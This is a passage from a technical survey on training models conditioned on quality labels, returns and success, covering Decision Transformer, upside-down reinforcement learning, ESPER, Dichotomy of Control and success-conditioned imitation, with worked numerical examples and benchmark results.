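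Lloret and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, had earlier trained a dialogue model on feedback from GPT-3.5. Its text stayed close to the starting model's, while their version of SteerLM drifted far from it and reached a very high perplexity. They had changed parts of the SteerLM procedure, so this isn't a direct test of the original.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models that have learned to follow feedback can accept critiques even when the critiques are wrong. For instance, if the critique in front of a maths problem praises a particular method, the model may use that method whether or not it works.

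### When the top label is not the best one

The top label, "high", was a poor choice for code partly because only about 3.5% of the code documents had it. Cui and colleagues describe these documents as unusually uniform in style. When they requested "high" on MBPP, the model wrote programs that averaged 1,474 characters, compared with 915 for "medium-low". With "high", 11.7% of the programs failed because the model tried to use outside software that wasn't available in the test, compared with 4.1% with "medium-low".

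A scorer's mistakes also matter more when excellent texts are rare. Suppose a scorer gives the top label to 80% of excellent texts and 5% of all others. If 10% of the texts are excellent, 64% of those with the top label are excellent. If only 1% are excellent, this falls to 14%, and a model that imitates top-labelled text perfectly will mostly write the kind of text that the scorer mislabels as excellent.

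Examples from Cui and colleagues show how a label can measure the wrong thing. The scorer gave 4 out of 5 to a solution to an algebra problem with a missing denominator, even though the solution ended with a request for it. A correct and clear explanation of basic logic got only a 3, because the scoring instructions reward advanced knowledge and obscure facts. So the label reflects a text's difficulty as well as its quality. This may be why "medium" worked best for school mathematics and "medium-high" for competition problems.

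On the mathematics data, a model trained only on the top-labelled documents eventually got worse as it repeated them, while models that also trained on lower-rated documents kept improving. All of these models had labels, so the experiment shows the value of keeping more data but doesn't compare labels with ordinary filtering.

A developer can choose a label by testing each one on questions similar to those users will ask, then measuring the best label's performance on new questions. With five labels, this takes little compute. If the best label differs between tasks, as it did here, the deployed program must also recognise the task. A user could write a critique instead, but Cui and colleagues' results come from a search over prepared critiques, so they don't show how well a user's first attempt would work.

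### What does a user get without a label?

The model trained on mixed data loses all of its average gain when the user sends no label. It then scores 46.8, the same as with ordinary training. By contrast, MeCo, which trains with web addresses, kept its gain after the addresses were removed. MeCo's training ended with plain documents of the same kind as those with addresses, whereas the mixed-data model's plain documents came from different sources than its labelled ones.

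The presence or absence of a label therefore indicated whether a text came from the two labelled collections. On MBPP, even the "low" label raised the mixed-data model's score from 52.1 to 61.5, as much as the best label did. Some of the improvement on the mixed data may come from identifying the source rather than from asking for quality. Cui and colleagues could test this by putting one fixed label in front of every document from the two collections.

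Condition dropout would give a missing label a clearer meaning, but it wouldn't give users the best text. A model that has learned to work without a label predicts p(y | x), which covers good and bad text in their usual proportions. For every user to benefit, the developer has to add the label automatically. A chat service can do this in the hidden instructions that precede a conversation, where Cui and colleagues put their labels during fine-tuning. People who download the model and run it themselves would have to know which label to add.

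A developer can instead label only the bad text, so that a prompt without a label elicits the rest. Castillo and colleagues describe a related approach by Maini and colleagues (2025), whose *Safety Pretraining* combined harmfulness tags with filtering, rewritten documents and examples of refusals. Because the four methods were used together, it is hard to know how much the tags contributed. Any harmful document that the scorer misses also goes untagged, so the model learns to produce similar text when a prompt has no label.

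## Does asking for a high return produce one?

A developer can label recorded actions as well as text. For recordings of a program playing a game or controlling a robot, an obvious label is the return, which is the total reward from an episode. The developer trains a model to predict each action from the situation and the return that followed, then runs the model with a high return specified. Quality labels for text usually have a few fixed levels, but a developer can request a return higher than any in the recordings. The result depends on both the model's actions and how the game or robot responds to them.

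### Learning from what each episode earned

Most reinforcement-learning methods estimate how much reward each action will lead to, or adjust the policy directly to earn more. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (2019) proposed instead making the return an input and the action the output. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) turned the idea into a working algorithm, in which the model receives a command to earn a certain return within a certain number of steps.

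In the simplest version, a program takes a state, a return and a number of steps, finds every matching stretch of recorded play, and counts how often each first action occurred. Most problems have too many states for exact matches, so Srivastava and colleagues trained a neural network to generalise from the recordings.

Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) explain in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* that the actions in a mediocre episode are the right ones for a policy that is supposed to earn a mediocre return. A developer can therefore use ordinary supervised learning on all the recorded episodes, including the bad ones, without an expert to imitate.

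Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the idea to transformers. Write s for the state, a for the action and r for the reward at each step t. The return-to-go R is the sum of the current and all later rewards in the episode. The network reads the returns-to-go, states and actions of the last few steps, and training minimises

loss = −Σ log π(a_t | R_t, s_t, recent steps),

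where π is the probability the model gives to the recorded action. For continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, Chen and colleagues used the squared error instead. If the rewards in a recorded episode are 2, 0 and 5, the returns-to-go are 7, 5 and 5. The model learns to predict the first action from a return of 7 and the other two from a return of 5. These numbers are oracle signals, because they include rewards that the player had not yet received.

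### The deployment loop

At deployment, the developer sets a target return for the whole episode. The model chooses an action, the program subtracts the reward received from the target, and the model chooses its next action with the new number. Here is an invented episode with a target of 8:

| Step | Return requested | Reward received | Remaining request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
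| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The episode earned 7 points, leaving a shortfall of 1. After the second step, the requested return was still 5 points with only one action left. If no action in that state can earn 5, the model has to act on an impossible request.

The subtraction also lowers the request after a good start. If the first action had earned 6, the next request would have been for only 2, even if a better result was still possible. The procedure aims for the target return, which isn't necessarily the highest one available.

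Upside-down reinforcement learning also counts down the steps, so the model in the example would receive 3, 2 and 1 along with the requests. *RvS* (2021) replaces the total with the average reward over the rest of the episode. Penalties can also make the request too high, because subtracting a negative reward raises it. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing task, this could push the request above any achievable return, so Srivastava and colleagues capped it at an estimate of the highest possible return.

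### Is it better than copying the best episodes?

Chen and colleagues tested the Decision Transformer on D4RL, a collection of recordings mostly from simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that 100 is an expert's level. Over nine datasets of walking and running robots, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7. CQL, a leading method that estimates the value of actions, averaged 63.9, and imitating all the recorded actions averaged 46.4.

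In another test, the player had to pick up a key in one room to earn a reward at a door two rooms later. Trained on 10,000 episodes of random actions, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 13.3% for CQL. But a model that imitated only the successful episodes did just as well, at 95.1%.

Copying the best recordings was also enough on many robot tasks. Imitating the top 10% averaged 56.7 over eight datasets, against 56.1 for the Decision Transformer. Asking for a high return made a clearer difference on Atari video games, where Chen and colleagues used only 1% of the available recordings. In Breakout, the Decision Transformer scored 267.5 (a professional player's level is 100), while imitation scored 138.9 with all the episodes and at most 108.2 with only the best ones. As with quality labels for text, weaker examples are most useful when there are few good ones.

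### Do returns follow requests?

Asking for a high return often produces one if that return is within the range of the recordings. Srivastava and colleagues ran one trained LunarLander model with many different targets and found a correlation of about 0.98 between the requested return and the average return achieved, even though the later stages of training used mostly high-return episodes. Some of their other models did not produce very low returns when asked to.

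Chen and colleagues report that the returns achieved almost perfectly matched the returns requested on the video game Pong and on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. On Seaquest, another video game, they had some success requesting returns above the best recorded one.

Bayes' rule shows why such success isn't guaranteed. With unlimited data, the trained policy is

π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) · P(R | s, a) / P(R | s),

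where β is the behaviour policy that produced the recordings. The request makes an action more likely if that action led to the return R more often than average. If no episode ever earned R from state s, the fraction becomes zero divided by zero. The network still produces an action, but this depends on how it happens to extrapolate. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same formula when the request contains several returns at once, one for each objective.

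Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, measured how closely several models match the return requested of them. They varied the target from the lowest to the highest return on D4RL's scale, ran 30 episodes per target, and calculated the root-mean-square gap between requested and achieved scores. The Decision Transformer's average error over nine datasets was 21.4 points. The model hardly responded to the request on HalfCheetah, where Chen and colleagues had reported an almost perfect match.

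On a HalfCheetah dataset recorded from a medium-skill policy, the Decision Transformer's usual score is 42.6. Suppose the requests are evenly spread from 0 to 100. A model that matched every request up to 42.6 and scored 42.6 on higher requests would have an error of 25.1. A model that ignored the request and always scored 42.6 would have an error of 29.8. The measured error was 29.2, so by this rough calculation the model seems to have almost ignored the request.

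This dataset is a hard test, because a single policy probably produced similar returns in most episodes. Chen and colleagues used recordings from a policy that was still learning, which should contain a wider range of returns. On that dataset, the measured error was 30.9, between the 29.1 expected if the model matched requests perfectly up to a ceiling and the 31.8 expected if it ignored them. The two findings may therefore conflict less than they seem, especially if Chen and colleagues tested a narrower range of requests.

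High returns don't show that a model follows requests, either. Yang and Zhang also tested QT, which pushes a return-conditioned model toward actions with the highest estimated value. It outscored the Decision Transformer on all nine datasets, but its average error was 34.2 points. QT might suit someone who wants the best possible result, but it is a poor choice for a game opponent of adjustable strength.

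### What the recordings must contain

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) asked *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* and proved a guarantee for the case of unlimited data and a perfect learner. It requires that:

- At least a share α of the recorded episodes from each starting state earned exactly the requested return.
- The rewards and next states are nearly deterministic. An action may have an unexpected result with a probability of at most ε.
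- The program subtracts each reward from the request, as in the deployment loop.

If an episode has H steps and each reward is between 0 and 1, then

requested return − expected return ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H².

For example, suppose episodes last 10 steps and results are unexpected one time in a thousand. If 10% of the recorded episodes earned the requested return, the average shortfall is at most 1.2 points out of a possible 10. If only 1% did, the limit is 10.2 points, so the guarantee is useless. In a fully deterministic environment, the shortfall is zero for any return that appears in the recordings, and requesting the best possible return gives the best possible policy.

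Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give examples in which the shortfall is about as large as the formula allows, so a better proof couldn't remove these requirements. Chance matters because a high return can come from luck as well as from a good action. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022) reports that when chance plays a role, repeated training may also never settle on a policy.

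Even when the environment has no randomness, the recordings may need to be impossibly large. In another of their examples, the player first chooses between a good room and a poor one. In the good room, one action earns 1 point each time, but the recorded player chose it only 10% of the time. In the poor room, one action earns half a point each time, and the recorded player chose it 50% of the time. In both rooms, the points stop as soon as the player does anything else.

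A return of 3 is much more common in the poor room, even though it takes six correct actions there and only three in the good room. Asking for 3 points therefore makes the model more likely to choose the poor room. Only a return of more than half a point per step would distinguish the good room from the poor one. In a 20-step episode, that means more than 10 points, which fewer than one recorded episode in ten billion earns.

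Methods based on dynamic programming avoid this problem. They calculate the value of an action from its immediate reward and the value of the state it leads to. They need recordings of each action in each room to determine that the good room is better, but they don't need a complete episode that combines those actions.

An experiment with a simulated moving point had a similar result. All versions used recordings of a random walk and differed only in their rewards. When a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, even the walks that reached it usually lost more points than they gained, and neither of the two return-conditioned methods learned to earn a positive return. When the reward increased gradually toward the goal, both methods did well, though not as well as IQL, a dynamic-programming method.

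The Decision Transformer compares more favourably when the data is a small set of good recordings. With only 25 human demonstrations of a robotic hand handling a pen, it beat both dynamic-programming methods that Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried. Those methods recovered when trained on 5,000 expert recordings.

### Joining parts of different episodes

Good actions may also be spread across episodes. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example with two steps and three states, pictured here as a hall, a garden and a kitchen. Players who start in the hall go to the kitchen half the time, but always make the wrong move there. Players who start in the garden always go to the kitchen and make the right move, which earns 1 point. The best plan from the hall is to go to the kitchen and make the right move.

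No recorded player did this, so the data has no example of a player who started in the hall and earned the 1 point we would ask for. If we ask for 0 instead, the model goes to the kitchen half of the time, but the request is still 0 there, so the model makes the wrong move. A dynamic-programming method would learn from the garden players that the kitchen is worth 1 point, and would then send the hall player there.

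If the developer changed the request from 0 to 1 when the model entered the kitchen, the model would succeed half of the time. But this wouldn't help a Decision Transformer that remembers starting in the hall, because no recorded player who came from there made the right move. In an experiment of this kind, a simpler return-conditioned network without memory reached the goal when most of the recorded players headed the right way at first, but failed when most went elsewhere. The Decision Transformer failed in both cases.

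Chen and colleagues did see some joining when they trained a model on 1,000 random walks to find the shortest path through a network of 20 points. Of the paths the model generated, 15.8% combined pieces of different walks. However, this model predicted a new return at every point, with a preference for short paths, which is similar to changing the request in the kitchen example and differs from ordinary subtraction.

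The weakness is severe in larger mazes. On two datasets of a simulated ant in a medium-sized maze, Yang and Zhang list scores of 4.3 and 1.2 for the Decision Transformer and 71.2 and 70.0 for IQL.

### Choosing the target

Requesting a higher return can make a model perform worse. Many developers start from the best recorded return. Chen and colleagues used roughly this value for Breakout and Pong, but about five times as much for Qbert and Seaquest. For most robots, they requested an expert's return. For HalfCheetah, requesting half of an expert's return worked better because the recorded returns were low compared with an expert's.

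For one method, Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried asking for 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 times the best return and reported the best result. This kind of search requires running the model in the real environment, which may be risky or expensive. People often train on recordings to avoid doing that.

Srivastava and colleagues let their models collect new episodes during training. To encourage improvement, they requested returns between the average of the best episodes so far and one standard deviation above it. For testing, they requested only the average, assuming the model could repeat what it had already achieved. They note that this assumption may not hold when chance plays a large role.

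A program can also draw the target from a distribution that favours high returns. Kumar and colleagues derived such a distribution by looking for the policy with the highest return that stays close to the recorded behaviour:

p(target = Z) ∝ p(Z) · exp(Z / β),

where p(Z) is the share of episodes with return Z, and β here is a number that controls the preference for high returns. Suppose 60% of episodes earned 0 points, 35% earned 5 and 5% earned 10. With β = 5, the program requests 0 points 31% of the time, 5 points 50% of the time and 10 points 19% of the time. It never requests a return that didn't occur. In practice, Kumar and colleagues used a normal distribution centred near the highest returns seen so far, and tested with a target one standard deviation above its centre, so their requests could go beyond the data.

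The Multi-Game Decision Transformer (2022), which plays dozens of Atari games, predicts returns from the current situation and applies a similar preference to them. The target therefore adapts to each game and each point in it, so the developer doesn't have to know what a good score is. Chen and colleagues had done much the same in their path-finding task.

Nguyen and colleagues (2022) instead trained the model to handle requests for returns that are too high. They took the best recorded episodes, labelled them with returns above the highest in the data, and penalised the model for departing from the recorded actions. An excessive request should then produce behaviour like that in the best episodes. This makes the exact choice of target less important, but the model still has no better episodes to learn from.

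### Checking actions against the request

*Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a check at deployment. Its system, Doctor, generates actions for many targets close to the requested return. It then estimates each action's return and carries out the action whose estimate is closest to the request. If the request is higher than every estimate, Doctor chooses the action with the highest estimated return.

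The error at each step is provably at most the gap between the request and the nearest candidate's true value, plus twice the largest error in the estimates. Generating more candidates can shrink the gap, but it can't correct bad estimates. On three robot datasets, the check lowered the average error from 26.2 to 16.2, from 12.9 to 10.4 and from 28.6 to 12.0. The second reduction is smaller than the variation between training runs. The check adds little time, because the network processes all the candidates together.

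Pei and colleagues also removed the best episodes from two datasets and requested returns near or above the highest that remained. Doctor still followed the requests more closely than the Decision Transformer. Low requests can also be difficult to match. In an example from a simple maze, requests for 10, 40 and 80 points produced returns of 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2.

Yang and Zhang changed the training instead. They train their model, Q-Align DT, alongside a second network that estimates the value of actions. During training, they randomly raise or lower the requested return and compare the estimated values of the model's actions before and after the change. They penalize the model if a higher request leads to a less valuable action, or a lower request to a more valuable one. They also train the second network on actions that the model chooses for higher requests, so that its estimates cover better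 behaviour than the average recording shows.

The average error over the nine datasets fell from 21.4 points for the Decision Transformer to 9.0. The table shows three of the datasets. The last column repeats the rough calculation for a model that scores exactly what is requested, up to its usual score, and gets its usual score when asked for more.

| Dataset and model | Usual score | Measured error | Error with perfect following up to that score |
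|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, learning policy: Decision Transformer | 36.6 | 30.9 | 29.1 |
| HalfCheetah, learning policy: Q-Align DT | 57.1 | 17.8 | 16.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium policy: Decision Transformer | 42.6 | 29.2 | 25.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium policy: Q-Align DT | 65.3 | 12.4 | 11.8 |
| Walker, medium policy: Decision Transformer | 74.0 | 30.7 | 7.7 |
| Walker, medium policy: Q-Align DT | 94.7 | 6.3 | 0.7 |

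On HalfCheetah, most of the improvement comes from Q-Align DT's ability to earn returns that the Decision Transformer couldn't reach. On Walker, the Decision Transformer could already earn fairly high returns, but they didn't match the requests, and Q-Align DT largely fixed that. Part of the overall gain comes from an extra layer that helps the network use the request. Without this layer, the average error was about 12.8.

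Q-Align DT also scored 85.6 and 76.2 on the two ant mazes where the Decision Transformer had almost completely failed. Both it and Doctor rely on estimates of the value of actions, which upside-down reinforcement learning was designed to do without. Those estimates can combine information from different episodes, but they are difficult to train. Rewards in the ant mazes are so rare that Yang and Zhang first had to prepare the second network with IQL.

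They also tested whether the requested return could control something other than the score. HalfCheetah's reward depends mainly on its speed, so they converted target speeds into requested returns, without further training. On a measure where 0 is perfect, Q-Align DT scored −142 and the Decision Transformer −765. Methods trained specifically to run at target speeds scored between −274 and −39, and the best of them also received a short expert demonstration of each speed.

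## When does conditioning on success select luck?

Suppose a player can choose a safe action, which always earns 5 points, or a gamble, which gives 10 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing. We record many players and train a return-conditioned policy, which predicts each action from the return that followed it. Every recorded episode that earned 10 points contains the gamble, so if we request 10, the policy always gambles and averages 1 point, whereas it would earn 5 if we requested 5.

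The policy has learned the recordings correctly, because the players who earned 10 points did gamble. But they also needed a lucky draw, which the policy can't repeat. More recordings wouldn't help, because they would contain the same pattern. More generally, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains that asking for a high return favours actions that sometimes turn out very well, which may not be the actions with the best average.

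In this game, a developer could try both requests and find that 5 works better. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which no request works. The player has three actions, and the recordings contain each equally often. The first always gives 1 point. The second gives 1 point half of the time but averages −2.5, and the third is a worse gamble. A third of the episodes that earned exactly 1 point came from the second action. If we request 1, the policy takes that gamble a third of the time and averages 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5 = −0.17 points. Any other return can only come from gambling, so requesting something else is no better.

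### Labelling episodes with an average

Paster and colleagues propose a remedy called ESPER, which replaces each episode's return with the average return of a group of similar episodes. In the first game, we could group episodes by action. Every safe episode would then get the label 5 and every gamble the label 1, including the gambles that returned 10. Conditioning on the highest label would produce the safe action.

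Longer episodes contain many actions and chance events, so ESPER learns the groups. One network assigns episodes to groups, and another tries to predict each next state from the earlier events, the action and the group. Training pushes the first network to make these predictions worse, so that the groups don't reveal how chance events turned out. It also rewards groups that help predict the player's actions, because otherwise the first network could put every episode in the same group. An ordinary return-conditioned policy then trains on the group averages.

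Paster and colleagues prove when a policy of this kind can reliably reach a goal, assuming unlimited data and a policy that remembers the whole episode. The condition is that knowing that an episode reached the goal must not change the probability of any next state, given the earlier states and actions. The goal of earning 10 points does not meet this condition, because the gamble always wins in the episodes that reached it.

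The tests of ESPER use the three-action game and two longer games, Connect Four and 2048. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except for a 20% chance of not placing a piece in the rightmost column. Half of the recorded games come from a player that only stacks pieces in that column, which wins only if the opponent doesn't block. In 2048, a sliding puzzle, new tiles appear at random, and the player earns 1 point for making a 128 tile. The best possible average score is 1 in all three games. ESPER is compared with CQL, which estimates the value of actions.

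| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-action game | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Decision Transformer's Connect Four score is uncertain but is given in the paper's text as no more than 0.2. A simpler return-conditioned network scored 0.24. In the game 2048, the return-conditioned policy did no better when trained on all 5 million recorded steps than on 5% of them, which fits the argument that more data can't remove this error.

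When nothing is random, each episode can form its own group, and ESPER becomes ordinary return conditioning. It scored broadly the same as the Decision Transformer on standard simulated robots. The grouping step is hard to train, and Paster and colleagues had to tune its settings separately for each game.

### Separating choices from chance

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, point out that ESPER handles random next states but not random rewards. Two groups of episodes can also have the same average return but very different behaviour. A policy that receives only the average would mix the two behaviours, even if they don't work well together.

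Their method replaces the return with a learned code, z, that summarises the coming part of the episode. Training predicts the recorded actions from this code under two constraints:

MI(reward; z | history, state, action) = 0

MI(next state; z | history, state, action) = 0

Here MI is mutual information. The code can contain information about the player's later choices, but once the current action is known, it can't add information about the reward or next state. At deployment, the program samples many codes, estimates the average return for each, and gives the policy the code with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that this estimate equals the policy's actual average return if the constraints hold exactly, the recordings match the environment, and the networks learn without error.

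Some earlier methods penalised the code for containing any information about the future. A strong penalty removes useful information about choices, and a weak one leaves information about luck.

One test in Dichotomy of Control has two levers. In one version, the better lever gives 1 point 90% of the time and the worse lever 10% of the time, but the recorded player pulled the better one only 10% of the time. Wins on each lever therefore make up 9% of the recordings. A policy conditioned on a win pulls each lever half of the time and wins 50% of its games. The paper's method came close to 90%, the best possible rate.

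Another experiment used FrozenLake, in which a player crosses slippery ice and may slide sideways. When 30% of the recorded player's moves were random, Dichotomy of Control and the Decision Transformer performed about equally well. At 50%, Dichotomy of Control did better at every level of slipperiness, and at 70% the Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain imitation. Dichotomy of Control also generally did better on simulated robots with added noise, especially on harder tasks. It doesn't solve the separate problem of joining good parts of different episodes.

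### When a policy trains on its own accidents

Upside-down reinforcement learning repeatedly collects new episodes, labels each with the result it achieved, and trains on them. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* shows that this can turn the best possible policy into a worse one.

Its example has two goals and two actions. Each action reaches its own goal with 60% probability and the other goal with 40% probability. The best policy always picks the action that matches the requested goal, so it succeeds 60% of the time. Suppose this policy receives each goal equally often, and we label its episodes with the goals they reached. Of the episodes that reached the first goal, 60% used the matching action, and the other 40% were failed attempts at the second goal. A policy trained on these labels picks the matching action only 60% of the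 time, so its success rate falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Further rounds of relabeling and training keep the success rate at 52%.

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) also found in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* that imitating relabelled episodes doesn't necessarily improve a policy. They describe a simple change that guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

A little randomness in the environment need not be a problem. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* that, under certain conditions, repeated training gives nearly optimal behaviour if the environment is close enough to deterministic. Their analysis assumes unlimited data and a finite number of states. They also note that Schmidhuber's original 2019 proposal recognised the problem with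 random environments and suggested using expected returns there, which is close to what ESPER does.

### Why imitating success can still be safe

Many developers use a simpler procedure. They collect episodes from one policy, keep the successful ones, and train the policy to imitate them. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) proves that this can't lower the success rate if the policy learns the successful actions exactly and success is the developer's true objective. The fall from 60% to 52% can't happen here, because an attempt at one goal never becomes an example of how to reach another.

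Let π₀ be the original policy. Write Q(s, a) for the probability that it eventually succeeds after taking action a in state s, and V(s) for its probability of success from s, averaged over its actions. By Bayes' rule, the policy that imitates success is

π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s).

Suppose the player uses π₊ for one action and then goes back to π₀. The probability of success is then the average of Q² divided by V, which equals V + Var(Q)/V. A variance can't be negative, so this is at least V, the probability of success under π₀. The same argument applies to each later action, so using π₊ throughout can't reduce the success rate.

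The relative gain from the one changed action is Var(Q)/V². Russo calls this quantity action-influence. It is high when the original policy tries different actions and they lead to very different chances of success. His identity states that three quantities are exactly equal in every state:

relative gain = Σ (π₊ − π₀)² / π₀ = action-influence.

The sum over all actions is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved. When the player uses π₊ for every action, the total gain is at least as large as the action-influence.

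Russo also shows that imitating success is an exact solution to a trust-region problem, meaning that it finds the policy with the largest estimated improvement within a limited distance of the old policy. The estimate is based on the states that the old policy visits, and the distance is the chi-squared divergence. In most trust-region methods the developer chooses the limit, but here it equals the action-influence, averaged over the states in successful episodes. A chi-squared limit restricts how common a rare action can become. If the old policy takes an action with a small probability δ, a fixed limit lets that probability rise only to roughly √δ.

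The method can therefore fail by changing too little. Russo gives the example of two slot-machine arms that succeed with probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505. The original policy pulls each equally often and succeeds half of the time. After training on the successes, it pulls the arms with probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505, so its success rate is

0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005.

The action-influence is (0.005/0.5)² = 0.0001, which matches the relative gain. Always pulling the better arm would give 0.505, so the method achieves only 1% of the possible gain.

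A developer can detect this before deployment by comparing the two policies' action probabilities in the states that successful episodes visited. If the policies are almost the same, there has been little improvement. The comparison needs no new episodes or scores.

The lever experiment in *Dichotomy of Control* fits this account. The recorded player won only 18% of the time and the return-conditioned policy won 50%, which was a large improvement but still far below the possible 90%.

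### Success has to mean the right thing

The player wants a high average return, but the gamble at the start of this section lowers it because the target there is to earn exactly 10 points. Russo describes a way to turn returns into success labels that preserve the player's objective. We scale the returns to lie between 0 and 1, then mark each episode as a success with probability equal to its scaled return.

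In the gamble example, a safe episode counts as a success half the time, a winning gamble always does, and a losing gamble never does. If the recorded players chose each action equally often, they averaged 3 points. Five-sixths of the successes are safe episodes, so imitating the successes raises the average to 4.33 points. A second round of imitation, using new episodes from the improved policy, raises it to 4.85. Requesting 10 points would instead have lowered the average to 1.

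Russo points out that repeated rounds could stall if the policy settles on poor actions, because the method never forces it to try others. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) examines where repeated rounds lead.

In practice, developers often count an episode as a success if its return exceeds a threshold. This can work better than the faithful labels. Russo proves that, in each state,

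gain with threshold / gain with faithful labels = √(action-influence with threshold / action-influence with faithful labels) × correlation.

The correlation is between how good each action looks under the threshold and how good it really is. A strict threshold can make good actions stand out more, but if it makes bad actions look better than good ones, the correlation becomes negative and the policy gets worse.

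Russo's example has 100 arms, which the original policy pulls equally often. One special arm has an average reward of 0.9, and its rewards are usually close to that. The other 99 average 0.5, but their rewards are often near 0 or 1. Russo gives these 99 arms slightly different reward distributions, but if we give them all the distribution in the middle of his range, we can calculate the effect of each threshold exactly.

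| Threshold | Special arm exceeds it | Ordinary arm exceeds it | Average reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | almost always | 50% | 0.508 |
| 0.80 | 92% | 30% | 0.512 |
| 0.90 | 58% | 20% | 0.511 |
| 0.97 | 11% | 11% | 0.504 |
| 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.501 |

The original policy averages 0.504, and faithful labels raise the average to 0.507. A threshold of 0.8 gives more than twice that gain because the special arm nearly always passes and most ordinary pulls fail. With a threshold above 0.97, an ordinary arm is more likely to pass than the special one, so training makes the policy worse. All the gains are small because only one pull in a hundred used the special arm.

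Asking for a high return can also make little difference. Rawat simulated a shop that sets prices for perishable stock over 20 periods with random demand. Plain imitation of the recorded prices earned 96.8% of the best possible average, the Decision Transformer earned 96.3%, and RvS, a simpler return-conditioned network, earned 97.0%. This may be because the total return depends on many random sales, so it is weak evidence of whether any one price was good.

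When 90% of the recorded prices were chosen uniformly at random, both return-conditioned methods fell to 86%, while imitation stayed at about 95%. Rawat attributes the drop to a lack of recorded examples that support the requested return, so it isn't clear how much of it came from selecting lucky episodes.

### How much of this applies to text?

When a language model writes, the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token. No outside luck affects which text results, so a model can reproduce a successful text by choosing the same tokens. If the scorer always gives the same text the same score, a model that imitated successful texts perfectly would succeed every time, even if only 1% of the original texts did. By contrast, someone who perfectly imitates the winners of a gamble with a one-in-ten chance still wins only one time in ten, because the outcome depends on chance as well as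 on the gambler's choices.

Real models don't imitate perfectly. Russo proves that when each action fully determines the next state, the success rate differs from that of perfect imitation by at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is the extra training loss per complete episode. In other environments, the bound also grows if the new policy visits states that were rare in the successful recordings. Even for text, guaranteeing a success rate within 10 percentage points of perfect imitation requires an extra loss of no more than about 0.03 bits over the whole text, or 0.00003 bits per token for a text of 1,000 tokens.

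Chance affects the outcome again when a program or another person adds to the text. Paster and colleagues list conversation among the tasks with random outcomes, because the same question can get different replies. A model that searches the web or runs a program with unpredictable results has the same problem.

If a scorer counts only correct answers as successes, "I don't know" never appears in the successful texts, so the model learns to guess even when it has no good way to choose an answer. This is a problem if the developer would rather have "I don't know" than a wrong answer, because success then doesn't match the true objective, as with the request for 10 points.

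The remaining source of luck is a scorer that can give the same text different scores. Suppose one answer always gets a 7, while another gets a 9 from one rater in ten and a 3 from the rest. A model trained on single ratings and asked for a 9 will always write the second answer, which averages 3.6. A scorer that makes the same mistake every time causes a different problem, because text that gets an undeserved 9 once will get it again.

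A developer can reduce the effect of noisy ratings by collecting several for each text and using the average as the label, much as ESPER averages returns. The developer can also train a model to predict the average rating and use its predictions as labels, which takes fewer ratings per text.

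## Why do policies ignore advantage labels, and what fixes it?

A policy conditioned on high returns can learn to gamble, because the return of one episode includes luck. An action's advantage, which is its average return minus the average return from the same situation, is a less noisy label. In the earlier game, the safe action averages 5 points and the gamble averages 1. Players who chose the two equally often averaged 3, so the safe action has an advantage of 5 − 3 = 2 and the gamble has an advantage of 1 − 3 = −2. Every gamble gets the label −2, including the ones that won. The advantage also accounts for how good the situation already was, so an ordinary move in a winning position has an advantage of about zero even though it leads to a high return.

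The recordings don't contain these averages, so a developer has to train networks to estimate them. One network predicts V(s), the average return from a state, and another predicts Q(s, a), the average return after a particular action in that state. The advantage is A = Q − V. A common shortcut uses only V and takes the next N steps from the recording:

A ≈ (rewards over the next N steps) + V(state after N steps) − V(current state).

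This averages out luck after the first N steps but keeps the luck within them. In the game, the gamble gives its reward immediately, so a winning gamble would be labeled 10 − 3 = 7 and look better than the safe action. A smaller N leaves less luck in the label but makes the label depend more on the accuracy of V.

### Robots that always get the positive label

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, used this shortcut to train a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The reward is −1 for each step, with a large penalty for a failed attempt, so V mostly reflects how many steps remain until the task is done. In the later stages of training, N is 50 steps, or one second. Suppose the value network predicts 400 more steps now and 330 more a second later. The advantage is then −50 − 330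 + 400 = 20, because the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction.

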